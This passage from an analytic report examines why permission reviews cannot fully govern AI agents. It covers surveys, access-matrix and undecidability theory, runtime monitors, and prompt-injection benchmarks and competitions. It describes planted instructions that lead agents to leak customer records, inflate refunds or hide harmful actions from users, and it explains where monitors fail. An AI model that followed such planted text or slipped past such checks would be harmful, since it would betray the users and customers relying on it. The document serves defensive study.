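The results may not carry over to real reviews. The students had a document that settled every case, whereas working reviewers often have to guess, but managers also know their own staff better than a student can know a fictional department. The share of excessive entitlements was also much higher than the specialists' estimate for real organisations, which affects how much harm mistakes do. If reviewers made errors at the students' rates on the 1,000 entitlements in the earlier example, they would remove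 about 174 of the 228 excessive ones, but also about 89 of the 772 needed ones. About a third of their revocations would be mistakes that could interrupt somebody's work, so it is not unreasonable for a busy manager to approve when in doubt.

### What organisations say about their agents

Much of the evidence on how organisations oversee agents comes from surveys, most of them paid for by companies that sell security products. The surveys show that reviews of agents are common. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 68% of organisations said they review their agents' permissions. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. An agent that nobody retired is like the two departed employees in the case study. A reviewer who doesn't know that the project has ended may well approve the agent's permissions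 again.

Organisations are also more confident about their agents' permissions than their practices justify. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm EMA for Cequence, a security company. Of those surveyed, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least-privilege access. At least 61% were therefore confident without giving agents least-privilege access. According to Cequence, the other two-thirds used broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never. The published figures don't separate these three groups, so they don't show whether organisations with regular reviews had less excess access.

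In a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Illumio, whose products restrict which systems can connect to each other, published the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

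Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the smallest share for any option. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do. If he is right, the first access review may be the first time anyone asks which permissions an agent needs. Some respondents (26%) were comfortable with AI granting or revoking access without supervision.

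Organisations may also struggle to tell which actions an agent took. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners. Two in five organisations, and 46% of those in financial services, said they could not reconstruct what an agent had done. Over half of organisations (53%) recorded agents' activity under a developer's identity or access token. A reviewer who sees that such an account used a permission last week cannot tell whether the developer or the agent used it. Acting on a review can also be slow, because 60% of organisations needed manual work to revoke a program's access.

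### What the surveys cannot show

Answers about visibility depend heavily on the question. In Illumio's survey, 84% claimed visibility, but only 23% claimed full visibility of the agents in their environment when Rubrik, another security company, surveyed more than 1,600 leaders. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that Rubrik's researchers think even 23% is probably an overestimate. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% were highly confident in their visibility, but 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about. Finding an unknown agent could mean that monitoring works, but it also means that the earlier inventory was incomplete and that any access review based on it would have missed that agent's permissions.

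Some respondents may also not know the answers. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, and 20% did not know how people oversee AI decisions at their organisation. EMA's sample included companies that were only evaluating agents, according to TechInformed, so some respondents may have been describing plans rather than agents in daily use.

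Figures on misbehaviour are also hard to interpret because they can combine different problems. In EMA's survey, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its "intended scope or authorized access", in TechInformed's words. If the support agent had opened a payroll file that its account had no permission to read, the enforcement point would have failed, and an access review would not have fixed that. The hostile ticket took the agent outside only its intended scope, and narrower permissions might have reduced the damage. The 65% figure therefore doesn't show how often a better review would have helped.

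In a different survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, which the security company Zenity commissioned, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. This suggests that the problem is widespread, but respondents may again have counted agents that used valid permissions in unintended ways. Survey answers also don't show how many excessive entitlements each agent has, which is the number an access review is supposed to reduce.

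### Measuring excess permissions directly

A direct measurement of excess access would compare the permissions an agent holds with those it needs. The usual shortcut is to compare the permissions an account holds with those it uses, as the vendor's analysis of cloud accounts mentioned earlier did. But neither that analysis nor the survey of GitHub workflows was limited to AI agents, so their figures can't be read as rates for agents. The test in which agents chose tools with more privilege than necessary measured the agents' choices, not how much access companies had given them.

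Counting unused permissions can also err in both directions. A permission that the support agent needs only for annual refunds may look excessive for eleven months. An excessive permission can look necessary because the agent has misused it, as with the hostile ticket. An auditor would have to compare each use with the agent's task at the time, and would need logs that separate the agent's actions from those of any developer whose account it borrows.

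## What a list of permissions can prove about an agent

Suppose a reviewer makes no mistakes, so the list contains exactly the entitlements an agent needs. What the list proves about the agent is then a question of logic, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. They can prove a good deal about what a program with a given list of permissions cannot do, but much less about how it will use them.

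### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a system's permissions as a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, a person or program that can act, and a column for each object they can act on, such as a file. The cell $P[s,o]$ lists the rights that subject $s$ has to object $o$. Part of the matrix for the company with the support agent might look like this.

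| | Ticket queue | Customer records | Email service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | read | send |
| Billing program | none | read, write | send |
| Support manager | read, write | read | send |

A reviewer who checks the support agent goes through its row, in which each right is one entitlement.

If the enforcement point checks every tool call against this row, the row limits what the agent can do. Write $L$ for the set of actions that the row allows. The enforcement point carries out a proposed action only if it belongs to $L$, so any sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that the agent completes satisfies

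$$a_k \in L \quad \text{for every } k = 1, \dots, n.$$

This argument doesn't depend on the agent's context, so the limit holds for every document the agent might read. If the reviewer revokes the right to send email, the agent can't use the email tool, however cleverly someone words a ticket. Testing can't give this assurance, because testers can only try some of the possible tickets.

The guarantee requires complete enforcement. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider of Cornell University points out that a monitor must receive every relevant step and that the program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. An agent that can run code may make enforcement incomplete. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that bypasses the company-controlled email tool by writing its own program to send email. They regard complete interception as an assumption about how engineers built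 the system, and recommend restricting or isolating code execution in high-risk deployments.

Someone also has to know what each tool does. A tool that fetches web pages can leak customer data, even though it sounds read-only, if an agent puts the data into the address it requests, because the tool sends that address to a server. Schneider makes the same point about a rule against sending messages, which works only if its author has found every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of a system.

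### Permission and authority

Even when permissions are fully enforced and the tools are well understood, a program may cause effects through other programs. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for everything it can bring about, directly or through others. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice can send Bob copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file without having permission.

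The support agent could get authority in the same way. Suppose a reviewer revokes its right to send email but lets it add notes to tickets, and the ticket software emails every note to the customer. The agent can still email customers, but its row of the matrix doesn't show this.

An analyst can calculate a cautious limit on an agent's authority by assuming that every program in the system is hostile. According to Miller and Shapiro, the agent cannot do anything outside this limit, but it might be able to do what is inside it. Knowing how some of the programs behave can rule out more actions. For example, if the ticket software sends notes only to the address in the customer database, and the agent can't change that address, the agent cannot use notes to reach a stranger. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege means least permission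 or least authority. A review that checks entitlements one by one tests only for least permission.

A program may also use its authority for the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing information.

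A reviewer would have approved the compiler's permission, since the compiler needed it to record statistics. Hardy writes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff granted this permission. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's inability to keep two sources of authority apart: its own permission and that of the user who ran it. His solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

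Part of this solution also works for agents. Software outside the model could look up who filed a ticket and give the agent access only to that customer's record for that task. The compiler's programmers could also tie each capability to the lines of code that needed it, but an agent has no separate code for the company's wishes and the customer's. One model produces every tool call from a context that contains both, so the model could still use a capability for something other than its intended purpose.

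### How rights can spread

The matrix may change after the review. Harrison and colleagues modelled these changes as commands, such as one that lets a file's owner give somebody else permission to read it. They call the starting matrix safe for a particular right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not contain it before.

"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak, meaning that a subject gains a right it did not have before. The proof constructs a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Subjects represent the cells of the tape, and rights represent the symbols written on it. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine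 whether that will happen.

Harrison and colleagues warned readers not to overinterpret this result. People can still prove that a particular system is safe. The paper gives an algorithm for deciding safety in systems whose commands each make only one elementary change, though Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. If nobody can create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe, but it may take impractically long. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper and corrected the proofs in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Miller and Shapiro complain that people often take the 1976 result to mean that nobody can ever decide the question, and cite three protection systems for which researchers have decided it.

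The question is easy for the support agent if it has no right to change permissions and no control over anyone who does. It is harder for an agent that can create accounts or, as in Parisel's example, approve other people's access to data. Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before the test, because an owner who could give a right away would make almost any system look unsafe, even if that owner is honest. An administrator may deserve that trust, but an agent that reads strangers' tickets does not, so an analyst should keep the agent in the matrix and assume that it may grant any right it can.

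### Three permissions and 120 sequences

Suppose the support agent's permissions never change, enforcement is complete and there are no indirect routes. At each step, the agent can read a ticket, read a customer record or send an email. The permission list therefore allows $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$ different sequences for a task of one to four steps.

A data leak by email requires the agent to read a record at some point before it sends an email. For sequences of $n$ steps, the number with this pattern is

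$$3^n - 2^n - n\,2^{n-1}.$$

The formula subtracts the sequences without the pattern from the total. In $2^n$ of the subtracted sequences, the agent reads no record. In the rest, it first reads a record at one of the $n$ steps, and each of the other $n-1$ steps has two options. A step before that read can be a ticket or an email, and a step after it can be a ticket or another record.

| Number of steps | Sequences allowed | Sequences with a record read before an email |
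|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | 81 | 33 |
| Total | 120 | 41 |

The list has to permit all 41, because the corrected invoice and the leak both consist of reading a ticket, reading a record and sending an email. This pattern is more common in longer tasks, and about 90% of possible ten-step sequences contain it.

A reviewer could eliminate all 41 sequences by revoking the agent's right to send email, which would leave 30 sequences that involve only reading. This would guarantee that the agent could not carry out any of the 41, but it could no longer answer customers. The other 79 sequences are not all harmless, since an agent can promise a refund without opening a customer record.

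### The undecidability theorem

The sequence count shows that a permission list cannot separate proper use from misuse. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that fixed permissions are "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors", and support this with a theorem about predicting agents.

Shi and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide for every agent whether it "will not generate any action sequence that violates the permission set" under any input. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every program.

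No checker can correctly classify every agent as safe or unsafe. To show this, Shi and colleagues take any program $M$ with input $w$ and build an agent instructed to ignore everybody, simulate $M$ on $w$, and carry out a forbidden action called DELETE_ROOT if and only if $M$ halts. The agent is unsafe exactly when $M$ halts, so a perfect checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

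The proof assumes an idealised agent that has unlimited memory and follows these instructions exactly. It rules out only a checker that is right about every possible agent, whereas a company needs to know about its own. As with the 1976 result, people may still be able to prove something about a particular agent.

The larger problem is that the theorem is about predicting a forbidden action, and an enforcement point does not need to predict it. DELETE_ROOT is outside the agent's permission set, so if the agent ever proposes it, the enforcement point checks the list and refuses. If $M$ never halts, the agent never proposes it. Either way, nothing gets deleted, and nobody needs to know whether $M$ halts. The theorem therefore shows a limit on checking agents in advance but does not weaken the guarantee from the access matrix.

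Real agents also run under finite limits. An operator can cap the context length and the number of rounds, which leaves only finitely many possible runs to check. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar impossibility result, but also shows that safety can be checked efficiently in its model if the verifier considers only a fixed number of steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) likewise finds that exact evaluation is possible for finite models.

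These results don't make the support agent predictable in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible tickets of 100 tokens, too many to try. The limits also have to apply to the agent, not only to the test. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a "slow copy" of a dangerous program, which wastes a set number of steps before it does anything. A checker that stops watching after that many steps would miss it. If the operator stops every run at the same point, the slow copy never acts.

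Shi and colleagues extend their argument to permission systems that take the current context into account. In their example, an agent lists the files in a directory, which looks harmless, to prepare for deleting everything. They argue that judging the listing correctly requires predicting every later command. But the enforcement point can allow the listing and block the deletion when it comes. They also argue that no filter can identify every injected instruction, since it would have to determine how arbitrary text changes a program's behaviour. This rules out a perfect filter, but an imperfect one may still stop many attacks.

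Shi and colleagues' conclusion about the misuse of permitted actions still holds. An agent with permission to read email may use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on what it has read. The support agent's three-step task already shows this without relying on the halting problem. But Shi and colleagues go too far when they add that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify risk in advance. A company can estimate the possible damage from the actions it permits, and use tests to estimate how often the agent misbehaves.

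### Rules that take the path into account

An enforcement point could remember what the agent has already done and use this to judge its next action. Kaptein and colleagues describe such rules with a function

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0,1],$$

which gives the probability that the next action would violate rule $j$. Here $A$ is the agent's identity and registered details, $P_i$ is its execution path so far, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is information shared across the organisation, such as which agents have opened confidential files. Ordinary access control, which ignores the path, is the special case that returns 0 for allowed types of action and 1 for the others.

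Some of their rules use only $A$, so software can check them before a task starts. One rule requires the digital fingerprint of the agent's definition to match the one the company registered. Adding this check to an access review would be useful because it confirms that the running agent is the one the reviewer approved. It would not detect the hostile ticket, because the ticket leaves the agent's definition unchanged.

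Another rule addresses data leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity rating, and when the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the rule takes the rating of the most sensitive source the agent has read and divides it by the maximum possible rating. If that source is customer records, rated 3 out of 4, every outgoing email scores 0.75. The corrected invoice and the leak get the same score, so this rule doesn't separate them either. It could trigger human approval for both, but a person who has to approve hundreds of invoices a day might start approving them without checking.

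Kaptein and colleagues combine the values $\pi_j$ that the rules assign into an overall score, $v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$, which they describe as the probability that the action violates at least one rule. The formula is correct only if the violations are independent. If two rules each assign 0.5 to the same problem, the score is 0.75, although the true probability might be 0.5. They acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violations, and that Kyvvu's implementation treats them as severity ratings.

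Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that prohibit some bad event. Whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone, and a violation must be apparent after finitely many steps and impossible to undo later. "Never email a stranger" is a safety property, but "every customer eventually gets a reply" isn't, because a reply could still come however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline would make it a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor stopped the program. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the events a monitor can block from those it can only observe.

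One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and blocks sending in the second state. Applied to customer records and email, this rule would block all 41 sequences in which a leak is possible, but it would also block every corrected invoice.

A better monitor for the support agent would use the details of each action. It could allow an email only to the customer who filed the ticket, and only if the agent had opened nobody else's record. This rule would allow the invoice but block the leak. It is still a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it. But the monitor must take the customer's identity from the login and the address from the customer database, because an attacker could write a false name and address into the ticket. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*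 (2026), which applied rules of this kind to recorded agent runs, reports that the more discriminating rules also depended on content that an attacker could write into. Later experiments test systems that track where data came from.

Some rules also depend on the meaning of a text. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) considers an assistant that can send email and transfer money. Software can reliably enforce a daily limit on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. But a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a person or program to judge whether the text contains personal data. That judgment will sometimes be wrong, and without better information, a company can reduce missed violations only so far before it has to block more legitimate messages. Ray adds that blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, so logs from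 an agent that ran without such a check may be a poor guide to how it would behave with one.

People can prove properties of these rules before the agent runs. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that takes a set of rules, a starting state and a description of a bad state, and looks for either a proof that the rules never allow the bad state or a sequence of steps that reaches it. This is more promising than predicting what the agent will do, because the rules are a short formal text and the proof covers anything the model might propose. A reviewer could reasonably sign such a proof together with the permission list. The proof would share the rules' limits, so it would not cover bad outcomes that nobody had described.

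### Why information flow is harder

A monitor can easily detect the leak of customer records once it has the recipient's identity. Subtler leaks may not be visible in any single run. Schneider explains that whether information flows from one value to another depends on what would have happened in other possible runs. A monitor that observes only the actual run lacks this information.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant. A user lets it tell colleagues when she is free, but not why she is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday if her Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday if that appointment is a confidential job interview. She is free on both days in either case, so either offer looks proper. But the choice of day depends on what the appointment is for, so a colleague who understood the pattern could learn about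 the interview.

Pandey and colleagues define the rule over pairs of runs, $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{low}(t) = \text{low}(t') \;\wedge\; D(\text{hi}(t)) = D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\text{obs}(t')).$$

In this formula, $\text{low}$ is the task and other ordinary input, $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive context, and $D$ selects the part of that context the agent may use, here the free and busy times. $\text{obs}$ is the agent's outward message, and $\alpha$ selects the aspects of the message that matter. If two runs have the same task and the same permitted information, the agent must disclose the same things in both.

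Any single run satisfies this rule, because a run compared only with itself shows no difference. So whenever a monitor that examines one run at a time raises an alarm, it flags a run that is compliant on its own. Pandey and colleagues conclude that such a monitor can't detect any of these violations without sometimes raising false alarms. The proof holds however sophisticated the monitor is. A company could still prevent the leak by blocking every message after the assistant has looked at the reasons for appointments, but this would also block many proper messages.

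The researchers also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost all the individual actions, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrail systems the researchers surveyed compares runs. A tester who does compare them needs many runs and gets only statistical evidence, because an agent's output is partly random and two offers may differ by chance.

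Some failures that involve several permitted actions are easier to detect. In another test by Pandey and colleagues, a live agent combined permitted actions in a way that exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. Checking whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but checking the actions together eliminated the failures. The hostile ticket is also easier to detect, because the wrong record and the wrong address both appear in a single run.

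### Are agents so different from ordinary programs and staff?

Non-determinism may not fully explain why access reviews work for conventional software but fail for agents. Conventional software is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, but agents are not. Kaptein and colleagues put non-determinism first among five properties that make agents hard to govern. The others are that agents choose their own tools, take a varying number of steps, may modify themselves and may work with other agents.

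The main problem would remain if engineers removed randomness from the support agent. The hostile ticket could still cause a leak, and would then do so every time. A reviewer can also understand what some random programs may do, such as one that picks a random customer for a satisfaction survey. What an ordinary program does also depends on its inputs. Hardy's compiler was conventional software, and it destroyed the billing file because a user typed the wrong name into it, so an access review would not have certified its behaviour either.

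The important difference between an agent and a conventional program is how much of the behaviour an input can select, and how well somebody can examine this beforehand. In a conventional billing program, outside text may affect behaviour in a few places, which a programmer can find and fix, as with SQL injection. In the support agent, any sentence in any ticket may affect any later tool call. Organisations have long combined access reviews with code review, testing and change control, but those added checks give weaker assurance when the behaviour isn't written in the code.

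Staff are a closer comparison. A support employee with the same three permissions could also email customer records to a stranger, and a convincing message might trick her into it. Companies accept this risk because they have other safeguards. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) lists supervision, approval requirements, separation of duties, professional judgement and the prospect of losing one's job or reputation. Some of these can be built into software, such as a rule that an agent's large refunds need independent approval. Others have no straightforward equivalent, because an agent has no career to lose and a company can't assume that the agent will recognise an unusual request and hold back.

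An agent's mistakes may also repeat more easily than an employee's. A fraudster who deceives one employee may fail with the next, and the employee may warn her colleagues. If a company runs many copies of the same agent, a ticket that works on one will probably work on others, and can do so many times before anybody notices. Agents also have an advantage, since engineers can put an enforcement point on every tool call, while a company can't check everything an employee says on the telephone.

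The conventional program most like the support agent may be a script interpreter, which carries out whatever instructions a file contains. Its permission list shows the most that any script could do, but little about what the next script will do. Companies manage this uncertainty by restricting who may write scripts. Unlike an interpreter, the support agent ignores many of the instructions it reads, but it has to accept text from strangers.

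## Experiments with hostile instructions in retrieved content

The support agent ignores many of the instructions that strangers write in tickets, and researchers can measure how often an agent like it follows them. They run the agent on a task with and without a hostile instruction in the documents it reads, then compare the results. The agent's permissions are the same in every run, so an access review would give the same result each time.

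### How the tests work

A tester first writes a legitimate task, such as sending a customer a corrected invoice. The tester then plants an instruction in something the agent will read during the task, telling it to do something the user never asked for, such as forwarding customer records to an outside address. After each run, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which it did.

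An agent that gets nothing done would also have a low attack success rate, so testers separately measure useful work, usually as the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both measures for the developer's own model and ten others. On one set of tasks, Nemotron 3 Ultra carried out the planted instruction in only 4.6% of attacked runs, but it completed only 21.7% of the tasks when nobody attacked it. Inkling 1T carried out the instruction in 45.4% of attacked runs, but its task completion fell only from 76.7% without attacks to 75.0% with them, so a user who checked only whether the job got done would have noticed almost nothing.

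### Early tests

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, made this design standard. It has 97 tasks in simulated settings such as an office and a bank, and 629 cases that pair a task with an attack. With no attack present, the models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test how well an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted indirect prompt injection, which NIST calls "agent hijacking". The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks for this agent, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The agent had the same model and permissions in both tests, so a company that had stopped after the first would have badly underestimated its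 risk.

The injection success rate also varies with task length. Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo and found that an injection arriving in the first round succeeded in 16% of two-round tasks, 40% of three-round tasks and 61% of four-round tasks. Longer tasks may differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the researchers' account of how an injection persists in the context.

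### Current models against one fixed message

Reflection AI reused tasks from AgentDojo and from AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents sometimes have to follow legitimate instructions they find in documents. Each model went through 949 attacked runs on AgentDojo tasks and 560 on AgentDyn tasks. Every attack used the same message, which was not tailored to the model or revised after failed attempts.

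Each model ran once without a defence and once with a short policy in its standing instructions of treating retrieved text as data and taking instructions only from the user. These are the success rates for five of the models.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks, no policy | With policy | AgentDyn tasks, no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
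| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Most models completed nearly as much useful work with the policy. A paragraph of text reduced Inkling's rate on the AgentDojo tasks from 43.4% to 1.1%, but an access review doesn't cover that paragraph. If a developer deleted it the day after the review, every entitlement would still be in order.

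Reflection AI says these figures measure resistance to one fixed attack. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have generally done worse against adaptive ones, where the attacker adjusts to the system's responses. Beam showed this gap when the security company Gray Swan tested it with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. The injection tests used 85 recorded agent runs. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking Beam against them.

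### Attacks that alter the task

Most benchmarks test attacks that try to give the agent a new task. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested attacks that leave the agent on its task and change the outcome. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence lists the refund as $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher sum is still using the refund tool for its intended purpose, so only the amount would look wrong, not the agent's permissions or the list of tools it called.

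Zhang and colleagues count a text as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its author has no authority to make. The buyer may say why she wants a refund, but she doesn't decide how much the platform owes her, so a false statement from her about the rules also counts as an attack.

The benchmark has 90 cases from office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. Each of five models went through 1,433 attacked runs without a defence and another 1,433 with each of seven defences. The attackers were ordinary participants, such as buyers and vendors. They knew roughly which decisions the agent makes but not the user's exact request or anyone's private records, and they had to plant their text in advance.

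Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average, from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. The share of tasks completed fell from 95.3% to 83.7%.

When planted text told the agent what goal to pursue, a defence that detects and removes suspicious text cut the attack's success rate from 15.0% to 2.4%. It was much less effective against false claims about the current state of affairs, whose success rate fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%, because these claims read like ordinary evidence and are harder to detect. A defence that restricts which tool calls the agent may make left the average success rate almost unchanged at 15.4%, because the altered call was one the task needed anyway.

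The agents often gave no warning of an attack. In a sample of runs without a defence, GLM-5 openly resisted the planted text in 25% and showed no visible reaction in 62%. The attack usually failed in the runs without a reaction, but the agent wrote nothing in its log to alert a later reader to the attempt.

The 17% rate is not a reliable estimate for agents in service today. All five models have newer successors, which may resist better. The researchers also chose tasks in which the agent had to make the decision the attacker was targeting, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that decision will come up. On the other hand, every request in the benchmark named the source that had the final say, and real users often don't do this.

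### Public competitions

A benchmark contains only the attacks that its builders thought of. Competitions pay other people to think of better ones.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an experiment with 44 scenarios that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, participants made more than 2 million attempts, caused about 60,000 policy violations (roughly 3%) and broke every agent. Participants could type to the agents directly as well as plant instructions in their data, so the 3% figure is not a rate for indirect injection alone.

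*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in late 2025 that covered only indirect injection. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

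The conditions favoured the attackers. They could see the agent's conversation up to where their text appeared, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. The organisers asked vendors to turn off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output, and most models ran without extended reasoning. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound on what a single planted text can do.

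The competition's definition of a successful attack was strict. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. Sending a customer's records to a stranger does much the same harm to the customer whether or not the agent mentions it.

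The success rate per attempt also doesn't show how many scenarios are vulnerable. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The researchers also took 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

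Gray Swan, which ran the competition, has repeated it several times in 2026 with newer models.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish prompt injection results in varying detail when they release a model. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers had published. Anthropic had given attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 by setting, by number of attempts (1 to 200), and with and without safeguards. OpenAI had given only benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google only relative improvements for Gemini 3. The rates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure would not show how widely a model's results can vary.

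The best-documented results are about Claude. Some come from Anthropic, and others come from three press articles: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and a VentureBeat article on Opus 4.8.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser agent, adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attempts without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones | Anthropic |
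| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacker, single attempts | 7.03% without safeguards, 2.09% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
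| Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The zero for Opus 5 is impressive progress, since browser agents read pages that anyone can write. But it applies to Anthropic's own software, and a company that builds the support agent on the same model may not get the same protection. The safeguards around the model mattered a great deal for Opus 4.5. An older set reduced the browser rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

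### From one attempt to the months between reviews

An access review covers a period, often three months to a year, and the agent may read many hostile documents in that time. Suppose each hostile ticket succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 0.1% and $n$ = 500, this is about 39%. Over six months, 500 hostile tickets is fewer than three a day, though many companies will see far fewer. For a busy, public-facing agent, a rate that looks negligible in a test report can still mean a substantial chance of at least one successful attack.

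Tests also rarely show that $p$ is as low as 0.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no failures in 949 runs on the AgentDojo tasks. If those runs were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.32%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one successful attack in 500 attempts would be nearly 80%. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a successful attack. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts on one assistant failed. He thinks that training models to resist injection is making attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

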